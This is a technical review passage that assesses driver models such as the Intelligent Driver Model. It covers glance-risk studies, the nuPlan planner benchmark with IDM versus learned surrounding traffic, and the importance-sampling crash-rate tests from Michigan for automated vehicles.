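The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports that single glances away from the road of more than two seconds significantly increased the risk of a crash in an American study of 100 cars. US guidelines therefore advise against in-car devices that demand such glances. But in a later and larger American study, shorter glances led to most of the rear-end crashes. Both findings can hold if each short glance is less dangerous but short glances are much more common. A driver who looks away for one second can still hit the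 vehicle ahead if it brakes hard during that second.

Olleja's thesis includes two manuscripts on whether drivers look away less when it is more dangerous. The data came from cars with a camera that tracked the driver's gaze. For one manuscript, Olleja and colleagues extracted 53 hours of steady car-following by about 50 drivers and sorted the glances by time gap. They then estimated the risk by counterfactual simulation:

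1. Take one of 174 synthetic rear-end crashes and remove whatever the following driver did to avoid it.
2. Let the driver look away for a given time, then react and brake.
3. Record whether the cars collide, and repeat for every length of glance.
4. Weight each result by how often drivers at that time gap take a glance of that length.

The estimated risk rose sharply at short time gaps, even though drivers who followed at 0.7 seconds shortened their glances a little, mainly the longest ones. Their risk was about 25% lower than if they had looked away as they did at 3.1 seconds.

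The other manuscript sorted glances by time to collision and found a much stronger response. Drivers seldom began to look away when the time to collision was below about 3 to 5 seconds. Average glance length stayed about the same, but long glances became rarer as the cars approached each other faster.

People therefore seem to respond much more to a closing gap than to a short one. This puts them at risk when they follow closely at the same speed as the vehicle ahead, because they have no cue yet to keep looking. Any model of glances would need to include the closing speed, because one based only on the time gap would miss this pattern.

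Both studies have limits. The company had employed the drivers to collect data, so they may have driven more carefully than most people. Olleja also could not tell who was driving when, so the data on the rarest situations, with the shortest gaps or the fastest closing speeds, might reflect the habits of only a few people.

### Leaving the braking to another model

The 174 crashes in the glance study came from a project that used separate models for the simulated driver's acceleration and braking. In *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) used a modified IDM for the follower's acceleration, with every negative value replaced by zero, and another model for all the braking.

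That model responds to looming, the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows on the driver's retina. The driver brakes once enough unexpected looming has accumulated. Looming still accumulates during a glance away from the road, because people perceive something from the corner of the eye, but it has a lower weight. The simulation focuses on the part of a glance after the time to collision has fallen below 5 seconds, since looking away before then does little harm.

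Wu and colleagues also found some German cases in which both cars were standing still until the driver behind pulled away and hit the stationary car in front. No model of late braking would produce these crashes, so the researchers added a rule that makes such drivers accelerate at 1.8 m/s² as if the road were empty.

This approach gives crashes believable causes, but it does not predict how often they happen. Wu and colleagues kept only simulations that ended in a crash after about five seconds, and weighted them to match data on real crashes. A developer can use the result to test whether an emergency braking system would have prevented a typical crash, but not as a human baseline for crashes per kilometre. The braking model's parameters came from only 13 recorded events.

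A related model in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation* (Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues, 2023) combined glances with sleepiness and drivers who brake less hard than they could. According to Olleja, the speed changes in the resulting crashes were on average about half as large as in crashes with a driver who never reacts. A simulation that models every human error as a complete failure to respond would therefore overstate how badly people crash, and probably also how much harm an automated vehicle could prevent.

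### Whether people take the model for a human

The study of 800 versions is part of i4Driving, a European Union project that develops simulated drivers for safety tests. The project's driver model can also change lanes and respond to social pressure, such as a car close behind. Its simulated perception includes errors and delays based on the same earlier research as several of the layers above. In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026) examined whether this model seems human to people who share the road with it.

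Thirty people in Munich drove in a simulator and interacted with a pink car. In one situation it joined the motorway in front of them, in another it overtook a lorry ahead of them, and in the third it had to swap lanes with them before a junction. Sometimes the i4Driving model drove the pink car, and sometimes a person in another room did. The participants believed a computer always drove it. They commented aloud as they drove and then rated how realistic the car's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7.

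Participants rated the model as clearly less realistic and less predictable than the human driver (p < 0.001 for both). Tang and colleagues then counted ratings of 1 to 3 as "computer" and 5 to 7 as "human", leaving out the 4s. These verdicts were correct 67% of the time, and Tang and colleagues conclude that people could not reliably tell the two apart. That conclusion is generous to the model, since guessing would have been right only about half the time.

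The published counts also seem to contain a mistake. They include 108 verdicts on the human-driven car, but 30 people rating it in three situations could give at most 90. The counts make sense if the labels for the true driver and the verdict were swapped. In that case, participants judged the human driver to be human in 68 of 79 verdicts and the model to be human in 40 of 77, or about half.

The comments are more useful than the score. Fifteen participants remarked that the pink car failed to merge and then drove along the hard shoulder or vanished. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a rule for finding a suitable gap that doesn't take into account the vehicles behind it, and to the lack of any provision for a failed merge. Sixteen said that the car cut them off sharply before the junction. Other complaints resulted from the experiment itself. For example, 26 people noticed the pink car's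 strong acceleration when it had to catch up with the lorry in time.

Most of these faults concern merging, lane changes and choice of speed, so a single-lane test of car-following cannot reveal them. They matter when the model simulates surrounding traffic, because the automated vehicle has to negotiate with the simulated drivers. None of the three situations was designed to require emergency braking, so the ratings provide no evidence about how realistically the model crashes.

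## The model as surrounding traffic in the nuPlan benchmark

nuPlan is a widely used public benchmark for planners, the software that chooses an automated vehicle's path and speed. Its simulator can surround the vehicle under test with cars that follow the IDM, so a planner's score depends partly on how those cars behave. In 2025 two research groups replaced the IDM cars with traffic that a neural network had learned from recordings. Both found the learned traffic more realistic, but they came to nearly opposite conclusions about which planners the IDM had favoured.

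### How a test runs

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Motional built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test starts from a moment in these recordings and lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives the positions and speeds of everything nearby, without sensor errors, and proposes a path. A controller turns the path into motion a real car could perform, and the simulation advances by a tenth of a second.

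The vehicle under test starts where the human driver was in the recording, but may then drive differently. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, because the designers considered their behaviour too uncooperative to model.

The score for one scene is:

score = (product of four checks) × (5 · time to collision + 5 · progress + 4 · speed limit + 2 · comfort) / 16

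Each check normally equals 1. A check falls to 0, making the whole score 0, if the vehicle causes a collision with another road user, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 metres into oncoming traffic or makes too little progress. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score. The terms in the second bracket run from 0 to 1. Time to collision is pass or fail, so a vehicle that fails only this test scores 11/16, or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Progress is the distance covered divided by the distance the human driver covered in the recording.

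The planner is at fault if its vehicle hits a stopped vehicle, a vehicle in front, or a vehicle in the next lane during its own lane change, but not if another vehicle rear-ends it. The comfort term covers only the tested vehicle's passengers, and the time-to-collision term leaves out vehicles behind. The score therefore does not penalize a planner for making the vehicle behind brake hard.

### Why the designers chose the IDM

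Unlike replayed traffic, IDM vehicles respond to the tested vehicle and to one another, which prevents many false collisions and lets a scene run longer.

Karnchanachari and colleagues also tried a learned alternative, a motion-forecasting network called LaneGCN. It predicted each vehicle's motion separately and sometimes put two vehicles on colliding paths. Its predictions also became unrealistic once a scene departed from the recordings, and it ran so slowly that the designers had to limit the number of vehicles. These problems made the IDM a sensible choice.

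### How an IDM vehicle finds its leader

The formula needs a leader, and on a city street it is not obvious which vehicle that is. nuPlan's program works in four steps:

1. Plan a route for the IDM vehicle along the centre lines of the lanes.
2. Widen the route into a strip as wide as the vehicle.
3. Take the nearest object that overlaps the strip as the leader, and ignore everything else.
4. Calculate the acceleration from the formula and move the vehicle along the centre line.

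A car in the next lane that signals and starts to drift across has no effect on an IDM vehicle until it touches the strip. It then immediately becomes the leader, often at a short distance. Suppose an IDM vehicle is travelling at 12 metres per second, with a desired speed of 15 and the other settings from 2000. It is accelerating at 0.4 m/s² when a car moves in 10 metres ahead at 10 metres per second. The IDM vehicle then brakes at 7.1 m/s², although 0.2 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact. A human driver would probably have eased off a second or two earlier and hardly braked at all.

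The designers knew that merging was "tricky" for the model. As a partial remedy, they describe stretching the outlines of all other vehicles forwards, each in proportion to its speed. Stretching an outline by the distance its vehicle travels in one second gives the IDM vehicle about one second's warning.

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, also describe vehicles driven by the model ignoring an attempted lane change and then braking too hard. They warn that planners can exploit such passive traffic to score higher.

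IDM vehicles also obstruct the tested vehicle at junctions, because they ignore anything outside the strip of road along their own path. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows one that keeps rigidly to its centre line and cuts into the tested vehicle's path, where a person would have steered slightly wide. Another always takes the right of way because the tested vehicle has not yet entered its strip.

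*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes IDM traffic as "unrealistically passive", which is only half true. IDM vehicles yield too much to a car that is already in front of them, which makes the planner's task too easy, but they yield too little to a car that is about to move in front of them, which makes it too hard.

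### The IDM as a planner

The IDM is also one of the planners tested in nuPlan. It follows the centre line of its route and uses the formula to set its speed. In a comparison by Dauner and colleagues, it scored 77 when the surrounding vehicles also used the IDM, while the best learned planner scored 72.

Karnchanachari and colleagues suspected that IDM traffic gave the IDM planner an unfair advantage, since the two made similar assumptions. Their results suggest that it did, but that the advantage did not decide the ranking. The IDM planner beat Urban Driver, a learned planner, by 76 to 67 among IDM vehicles, and by 73 to 68 when the traffic replayed its recorded movements.

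Dauner and colleagues then built a much stronger planner, PDM-Closed, from the same formula. It computes 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and simulates each for four seconds, assuming that everyone else holds their speed. It then picks the best, and brakes hard if even that one would collide within two seconds. PDM-Closed scored 92, and a hybrid version with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition. Part of its success surely comes from ranking the candidates with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score.

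### Replacing the IDM with SMART

Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM traffic with SMART, a neural network that predicts each vehicle's next half-second of movement much as a language model predicts the next word, using a vocabulary of 1,024 standard movements. It takes into account the map and all nearby vehicles, including those in other lanes. The researchers trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes.

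Over eight seconds, SMART vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from where the real vehicles had been, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM vehicles. That comparison favours SMART because it had learned from recordings of the same kind. On a broader realism measure from a Waymo competition, SMART scored 0.76 and the IDM 0.62. SMART scored higher on where its vehicles drove and how they interacted, but both models scored 0.48 on speeds and accelerations.

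The researchers then tested 13 planners and the human driver's recorded path in both kinds of traffic. They used Val14, a set of 1,090 varied scenes, and Test14-hard, a set of 280 scenes in which PDM-Closed had done badly. Each cell shows the score among IDM vehicles first, then the score among SMART vehicles.

| Planner | Method | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's recorded path | – | 80 → 76 | 69 → 64 |
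| IDM | Rules | 77 → 77 | 62 → 55 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 → 89 | 76 → 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 93 → 89 | 76 → 72 |
| GameFormer | Rules and learning | 82 → 78 | 70 → 62 |
| DTPP | Rules and learning | 64 → 62 | 47 → 47 |
| PLUTO | Rules and learning | 87 → 84 | 76 → 69 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 51 → 43 | 41 → 38 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 56 → 50 | 43 → 41 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 70 → 65 | 58 → 51 |
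| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 → 72 | 59 → 58 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 55 → 53 | 37 → 38 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 → 78 | 68 → 63 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 → 90 | 85 → 82 |

Nearly every score fell, usually by two to eight points. The biggest drops were in time to collision, progress, comfort and collisions, all of which depend on other drivers. Scores for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit hardly changed. This pattern fits the explanation that IDM vehicles had been leaving large gaps and yielding early.

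Hagedorn and colleagues also conclude that IDM traffic distorts the rankings, but their results show little distortion. On Val14, CaRL broke a three-way tie for first place, the IDM planner pulled ahead of PlanTF, and PDM-Open overtook GC-PGP. On the hard scenes, Diffusion Planner passed GameFormer and PlanTF passed the IDM planner. In each case the planners had started with similar scores. Judging by these two sets, a developer choosing between planners would mostly have made the same choice with IDM traffic as without it, but would have expected the chosen planner to drive better than it did.

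On Val14, planners that learned by imitating people lost 5.2 points on average, and rule-based planners lost 2.0. On the hard scenes, the imitators lost 2.8 and the rule-based planners 4.5. The researchers take this to mean that fixed rules cope well with simple traffic but not with difficult interactions. However, the rule-based group has only two planners. One of them, PDM-Closed, lost 2 points on the hard scenes, less than the average imitator, so the reversal comes entirely from the other, the IDM planner, which lost 7.

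SMART may also have caused some of the decline. nuPlan counts hitting a vehicle in front as the planner's fault, even if that vehicle has just swerved there for no good reason. Hagedorn and colleagues do not report how often SMART vehicles swerved like this.

### Where planners did better than before

Scores fell less, and sometimes rose, in scenes with several lanes and a lot of interaction, such as lane changes, turns at junctions, and passenger pick-up and drop-off areas. In these scenes, planners had been losing points because IDM vehicles don't respond to vehicles in the next lane. The effect was strongest when the IDM planner drove among IDM vehicles, because neither side responded to the other until they were in the same lane. Switching the surrounding traffic to SMART raised that planner's score by up to 12%.

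SMART also created situations that IDM traffic never produces. In one scene, a SMART vehicle turned right and stopped at the side of the road, and CaRL steered around it.

Hagedorn and colleagues looked at lane changes more closely with interPlan, a set of altered scenes in which the vehicle has to change lanes to follow its route. They used ten scenes for each level of traffic (light, medium and dense). In light traffic, several planners scored higher when SMART controlled the surrounding vehicles, including GameFormer (from 16 to 30) and CaRL (from 63 to 69). In medium traffic, Diffusion Planner's score rose from 21 to 40.

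Most of the learned planners' scores dropped sharply in dense traffic. PlanCNN and GC-PGP fell from 61 to 0, DTPP from 73 to 24, and CaRL from 66 to 29. CaRL had trained among IDM vehicles and may have learned to rely on drivers who always give way. The rule-based planners' scores dropped less. The IDM planner fell from 63 to 53, the highest score of any planner in dense SMART traffic.

This supports simple rules, but only to a limited extent. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, as Dauner and colleagues acknowledge, and the IDM planner just follows a centre line. The planner that scored best in the lane-changing test therefore probably never tried to change lanes. Staying in lane is safer than forcing a way into another, but a vehicle that never changes lanes will miss any turning that requires it to.

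The individual figures are also uncertain. With ten scenes per level of traffic, a single scene that goes from a perfect score to zero lowers the average by 10 points. Among IDM vehicles, GC-PGP scored 17 in medium traffic and 61 in dense traffic, which has no obvious explanation. No one can check whether SMART behaves realistically in the dense scenes, because interPlan's designers created those scenes by adding vehicles to the recordings.

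### A second learned model

Peng and colleagues generated traffic with a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into paths for the vehicles. They compared this traffic with the recordings and with IDM traffic on the hard scenes, using Diffusion Planner to drive the tested vehicle.

| | Recorded traffic | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from recorded times to collision (× 0.01) | – | 6.15 | 1.49 |
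| Diversity of paths (entropy) | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 4.36% | 0% | 4.79% |
| Collisions among surrounding vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
| Collisions with the tested vehicle | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

The first row compares two distributions and would be zero if they were identical. The IDM's figure is four times as high as the learned model's because IDM vehicles keep longer times to collision than real drivers do. A planner tested among them will have too few close encounters. Diversity is lower because IDM vehicles can only follow centre lines.

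IDM vehicles rarely hit one another, but the last row shows that they collided with the tested vehicle more often than the learned vehicles did. Cautious vehicles therefore do not necessarily make traffic safe. Peng and colleagues attribute the collisions to late reactions, because an IDM vehicle responds only to what is directly ahead. This explanation is plausible, but the figures come from tests of one planner and are given without a margin of error.

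IDM vehicles never left the road, while 4.8% of those driven by the learned model did. The recorded vehicles did so 4.4% of the time, either because people really do cross the edge of the mapped road, for example into driveways, or because the labels, which Motional's software generated automatically, are slightly off. The recorded vehicles also "collided" with one another in 0.40% of cases, which must be mostly labelling error. On both measures the learned model was only slightly worse than the recording it imitated.

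Part of this resemblance comes from the design, in which the network controls only the vehicles that interact most with the tested one and the rest repeat the recording. This selection cannot explain much of the improvement in time to collision, though, because Nexus, an earlier model without it, had a divergence of 1.80.

### Why the two studies disagree

The next table gives Peng and colleagues' scores on the hard scenes for the planners that Hagedorn and colleagues also tested. The last column shows how each planner's score changed when Hagedorn and colleagues switched from the IDM to SMART.

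| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Change | Change with SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's recorded path | 69 | 86 | +17 | −5 |
| IDM | 62 | 57 | −5 | −7 |
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 67 | −8 | −2 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 67 | −9 | −4 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 46 | +3 | −2 |
| Urban Driver | 49 | 56 | +7 | −3 |
| PlanTF | 60 | 73 | +13 | −1 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 | 76 | +7 | −5 |

The two groups' scores in IDM traffic agree to within a point, except for Urban Driver, which exists in several versions. Their results differ when a learned model controls the traffic. Peng and colleagues found that planners that imitate people mostly scored higher than in IDM traffic and rule-based planners scored lower, so that Diffusion Planner and PlanTF overtook PDM-Closed. With SMART controlling the traffic, PDM-Closed stayed well ahead of both.

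The best clue to the difference is how the human driver's recorded path scored. The path cannot react to anything, so it scores well only if the other vehicles do roughly what they did in the recording. In Val14 it scored 94 when all the traffic repeated the recording and 80 among IDM vehicles. In the learned traffic of Peng and colleagues it again scored 94, on a random selection of scenes. Their traffic must therefore stay close to the recording, which is expected because many of the vehicles replay it. A planner trained to imitate human drivers in such recordings will fit in well with this traffic.

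SMART traffic departs further from the recording than IDM traffic does, and the human driver's path scored even worse in it. Planners trained on recordings then face situations unlike those they learned from.

Neither result shows which simulated traffic responds more like real drivers when a vehicle does something unexpected. Developers therefore have reason to be wary of any ranking that holds in only one kind of traffic. For example, PDM-Closed beat the plain IDM planner on the hard scenes in every kind of traffic tested, but whether it beats Diffusion Planner depends on which network controls the other cars.

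### How much comes from the scoring

The scoring method may also account for some of the changes. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) argues that more reactive traffic makes it harder to follow the human driver's recorded path. If a benchmark rewards closeness to that path, scores will fall even if the driving is just as good.

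They tested their own planner on 150 scenes from Waymo's recordings, using 25 rules. On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, the planner did as well as the recorded human on average, with a difference of 0.04 percentage points. On two rules that measured closeness to the recorded path, it did 10.1 percentage points worse.

This shows that such rules can penalise a planner merely for being different. It is weak evidence about nuPlan, because Hajieghrary and colleagues used only IDM traffic and did not measure the effect of changing it. They also say that nuPlan's closed-loop score contains no such rule.

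The progress term depends on the recording, because Karnchanachari and colleagues divide the vehicle's progress by the human driver's. If the human covered 150 metres and a simulated queue holds the planner to 120, the progress term falls to 0.8 and the planner loses 6 points, even if it drove perfectly. This could explain some of the losses with SMART, because progress was among the terms that fell, but it cannot explain the losses in comfort or time to collision, which do not depend on the recording.

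### Learned traffic and rare events

Learned traffic is least reliable on collisions, which matter most in safety tests. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models in Waymo's 2024 competition for simulated traffic had collision rates of about 4% and left the road in 1% to 2% of cases. The scenes in Waymo's data last nine seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second covers 90 metres. The paper cites a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco. At that rate, a given driver would crash about once in 275,000 such scenes.

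Those excess collisions hardly matter when a developer compares the comfort or progress of two planners, but they would badly distort any estimate of how often an automated vehicle crashes.

Cornelisse and colleagues reduced the problem by training simulated drivers through practice with one another, rewarding them for reaching a destination and penalising them for crashing or leaving the road. In 10,000 new scenes, 0.44% of the vehicles in an average scene collided and 0.31% left the road. These rates are much lower, but they still amount to a crash roughly every 10 kilometres. The drivers also had no incentive to behave like people, so they may not drive realistically.

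More data of the same kind may not solve this. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* points out that recordings show what drivers did, but not what they would have done if the vehicle beside them had behaved differently. A simulator has to predict that whenever a planner departs from the recording. The survey suggests collecting the missing data by having automated vehicles deliberately provoke responses on real roads under controlled conditions. It also notes that models trained only to match recorded paths cannot predict inattention or misjudgement, and that researchers have not agreed on what "realistic" traffic means.

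The IDM does not represent inattention either, and its response to a merging car is plainly wrong, but its errors are easy to trace. When an IDM vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², an engineer can work out why from the gap and the two speeds. If a learned vehicle collides with the one under test, someone has to examine the case to find out whether the fault lies with the planner or the network.

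## Estimating crash rates with the Michigan accelerated tests

To estimate how often an automated vehicle would crash, researchers at the University of Michigan simulate drivers who brake, accelerate and change lanes as often as recorded drivers do in the same situation. If those frequencies are measured correctly, simulated crashes should be about as rare as real ones. The nuPlan tests can't provide this estimate with either kind of traffic they use.

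However, testing is slow because crashes are rare. American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 850,000 km. To estimate a crash rate to within 20% with 80% confidence, a researcher needs about 41 simulated crashes, whatever the rate. If one simulated drive in ten million ends in a crash, getting 41 crashes takes about 410 million drives.

### Making danger common, then correcting for it

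The Michigan group addresses this problem with importance sampling, which makes rare events common in a simulation and then scales down their contribution to the result. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) applied it to an automated vehicle following a human driver. They modelled the human on 163,332 stretches of car-following extracted from 1.3 million miles of recorded driving. The human driver's next acceleration depends on the car's current acceleration and speed, plus a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. The automated vehicle uses a simple controller that aims for a time gap of two seconds, and neither vehicle uses the IDM.

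For the accelerated tests, the researchers worked out the most probable sequence of leader accelerations that would cause a crash at a given moment. They shifted the leader's random accelerations towards that sequence and varied the target moment from one drive to the next. In a typical crash, the leader speeds up, the automated vehicle accelerates to catch up, and the leader then brakes hard.

The estimate of the crash rate is:

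crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / f∗(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated drives, xᵢ is the leader's motion in drive i, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The probability of that motion is f(xᵢ) in ordinary driving and f∗(xᵢ) in the accelerated test. If the test makes a motion 1,000 times as common as in ordinary driving, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

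Suppose a leader brakes hard in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary drives, and the automated vehicle hits it in a tenth of those cases. The true crash rate is one per million drives. An accelerated test makes the leader brake hard in half of all drives, so 10,000 drives produce about 5,000 hard stops and 500 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 10,000, which is one per million. Random variation would typically shift this estimate by about 4%, and an ordinary simulation would need more than 500 million drives to be as precise.

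Zhao and colleagues ran both kinds of simulation until they reached the precision described above, 20% with 80% confidence.

| Event | Ordinary drives needed | Accelerated drives needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 |
| Gap below 9 metres | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 |

The method saves the most drives when the event is rarest, but only if the researcher skews the right things. When Zhao and colleagues drew the leader's accelerations from a uniform distribution, a million drives did not give a stable estimate. The leader sped up and slowed down at random, which was not hard for the car behind to follow.

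### Errors that more simulation cannot remove

The 4% in the worked example is sampling error. Running more drives reduces it but does not reduce model error, which is a mistake in f itself.

Suppose distracted drivers behind the automated vehicle also run into it in two of every million drives, so the true crash rate is three per million. If the simulated drivers never look away, f is zero for these events. Even if the test forced distraction into half its drives and produced thousands of rear-end crashes, each would have a weight of zero, and the estimate would still be one per million. Running a million drives instead of 10,000 would cut the typical random error from 4% to 0.4%, but the estimate would still be a third of the true rate.

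Probabilities that are merely too low also distort the estimated crash rate. If real lead drivers brake hard ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes that follow hard braking is ten times too low. Errors multiply when a crash takes several steps. A model that underestimates the probability of each of ten steps by 20% gives the whole sequence about a tenth of its true probability.

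The leader in the 2016 study probably has this fault. With the published settings, its acceleration has a standard deviation of about 0.75 m/s², so braking at 6 m/s² is eight standard deviations from the mean. A normal distribution produces braking that hard about once in ten million years of driving, far less often than real drivers do. The researchers had also averaged the recorded accelerations over 16 readings, or 1.6 seconds, which makes short, hard braking look gentler than it was.

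The accelerated estimates agreed with ordinary simulations that used the same model of the leader. This confirms the reweighting, but the comparison could not have revealed an error in the leader model, because both simulations would share it.

### A motorway full of recorded habits

Importance sampling becomes harder with more vehicles, because the weight of a drive is a product of one ratio per vehicle per time step. With 20 cars and 60 steps, there are 1,200 ratios. Even if each is typically within 10% of 1, the product varies by a factor of about 30 in either direction, so a few drives account for most of the average.

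Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this problem by interfering with the surrounding traffic as little as possible. The surrounding vehicles normally followed recorded driving habits. At a dangerous moment, the program picked one of them and made it more likely to do something risky. It adjusted fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the automated vehicle, so most of the ratios were exactly 1.

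To choose the vehicle and the manoeuvre, the program multiplies how often drivers make a manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash. Suppose a driver cuts in with probability 0.001 and a cut-in would cause a crash one time in five, while the driver brakes with probability 0.01 and braking would cause a crash one time in a hundred. The products are 0.0002 and 0.0001, so a program using only these products would choose the cut-in twice as often as braking. If it uses the recorded probabilities half the time and the products the other half, it chooses the cut-in with a probability of about 0.334. The weight is then 0.001/0.334, or about 0.003.

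The IDM has three roles in this study. In the first, Feng and colleagues considered it as a model of the surrounding traffic and rejected it. They simulated 20,000 km with IDM settings fitted to drivers in Virginia and another 20,000 km with settings fitted in Shanghai. They judged the resulting speeds and gaps "abnormal and unnatural", and blamed a lack of randomness and flexibility. They had no recordings from those two places, so they could not measure the mismatch, but their judgment fits what other researchers have found about IDM drivers that are identical and never vary their behavior.

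The IDM also helps to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous. The automated vehicle's responses are not known in advance, so the program predicts them with a stand-in built from the IDM and MOBIL, a lane-changing rule that takes into account how hard a lane change would make others brake. An imperfect model is safe to use here because the program still follows recorded driving habits part of the time, so it can produce any manoeuvre that the traffic model allows, and the weights correct for how often it chooses each one. A poor prediction slows the test but does not change the value it converges on, although a very poor one could cause a short test to miss some kind of crash.

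The IDM and MOBIL controlled one of the two automated vehicles under test, and that vehicle crashed once every 826,000 km. The other, controlled by a neural network, crashed once every 2.5 million km, although it kept shorter distances. The accelerated test needed about 500 times fewer drives for the IDM vehicle and 6,000 times fewer for the other. On 500 processor cores, testing the IDM vehicle took just over three minutes instead of 19 hours.

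Feng and colleagues compare these figures with one crash every 771,000 km for American drivers on highways, and conclude that the IDM vehicle is about as safe as a person. The comparison is weak because the human figure comes from real roads, while the simulated traffic reproduces only dry roads in daylight. Feng and colleagues also tested the simulated traffic against recorded speeds and gaps, not crashes. The most direct check would have been to replace the automated vehicle with a simulated human and see whether it crashed about every 771,000 km.

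In these tests, the probability that a surrounding vehicle brakes harder than 4 m/s² is also zero, so the estimate leaves out every crash that begins with such braking.

Inattention is harder to trace. The simulation draws a new action for each driver every second, using frequencies that depend on speeds and distances but not on what the driver was doing a second earlier. Suppose real drivers miss what is happening ahead 1% of the time, always by looking away for three seconds, which they would do about once every 300 seconds. If a simulated driver instead had an independent 1% chance of missing each second, three missed seconds in a row would occur only about once every million seconds. The simulation would have the right total amount of inattention but almost none of the long lapses that cause crashes.

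*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021), which also starts from Michigan recordings, warns that small errors in simulated behaviour compound as a simulation runs, until the traffic no longer resembles real traffic.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In the 2021 method, the designers wrote the rule for choosing dangerous manoeuvres. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose them instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error, made no progress because so little of the training data related to crashes. In one comparison, the network learned after the researchers discarded every moment without danger, which removed 99.3% of the time steps. Mcity, the university's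 test centre for automated vehicles, gives another driver running a red light as an example of the moments kept.

In the resulting traffic, about one 400-metre drive in 310 ended in a crash, compared with one in 6.3 million when traffic followed recorded driving habits. After reweighting, the test reached the required precision with 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. The simulated vehicle is called AV-I, as was the IDM vehicle of 2021. If the design is also the same, the IDM again represents the automated vehicle, not the human drivers around it.

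The researchers also tested a real automated car on two tracks in Michigan. Its software received the positions of virtual vehicles as though they were on the track, so a virtual driver could cut in dangerously without putting anyone at risk.

Feng and colleagues describe the accelerated results as unbiased, by which they mean that the results have the same expected values as those from the simulation of recorded habits. They compared crash types, speed differences at impact and near misses against that same simulation. They then argue that the simulation's results can represent real-world safety because its traffic comes entirely from recorded driving. This does not follow, because a traffic model can reproduce ordinary driving well and still be badly wrong about crashes, as the thousands of excess collisions from the fitted IDM variants showed.

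### Checking against a real roundabout

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, compared simulated crashes with real ones. They chose a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan and roadside sensors that track every vehicle. Their learned traffic simulation, NeuralNDE, produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types and the crash severity also resembled those in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

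The match in crash rate is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers set it. NeuralNDE works in three stages:

1. A neural network predicts the next movement of every vehicle. On its own it crashes far too often.
2. If the prediction contains a crash, the program lets it happen with a certain probability.
3. Otherwise, a second network alters the movements to prevent the crash.

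The researchers adjusted the second-stage probability until the simulated crash rate matched the real one. If the simulated rate was twice the roundabout's, they halved the probability and ran the simulation again. They then set a separate probability for each type of crash, so the mix of crash types also matches the real one by construction.

They did not adjust severity in this way, so the agreement there is better evidence, though getting the types right must help. The distances between vehicles in near misses also matched, as did the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. This is the strongest check in the Michigan work, but it covers one low-speed roundabout. Repeating it elsewhere would require detailed tracking and a long crash record.

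It is also uncertain whether the adjustment would stay accurate in a test. The researchers set the probabilities so that simulated people would hit one another at the right rate. When an automated vehicle replaces one of those people, the network will predict different crashes, and the old probabilities may be wrong. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently around automated vehicles and that the model may therefore need further development.

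The IDM has only a minor part in NeuralNDE. To simulate a small road network, the researchers used a learned model for traffic at a roundabout and a junction, and the IDM for traffic on the roads between them. This division seems sensible because the IDM is best at following another car along a plain stretch of road. However, the demonstration provides little evidence about real streets, because its "real" traffic came from the SUMO simulator.

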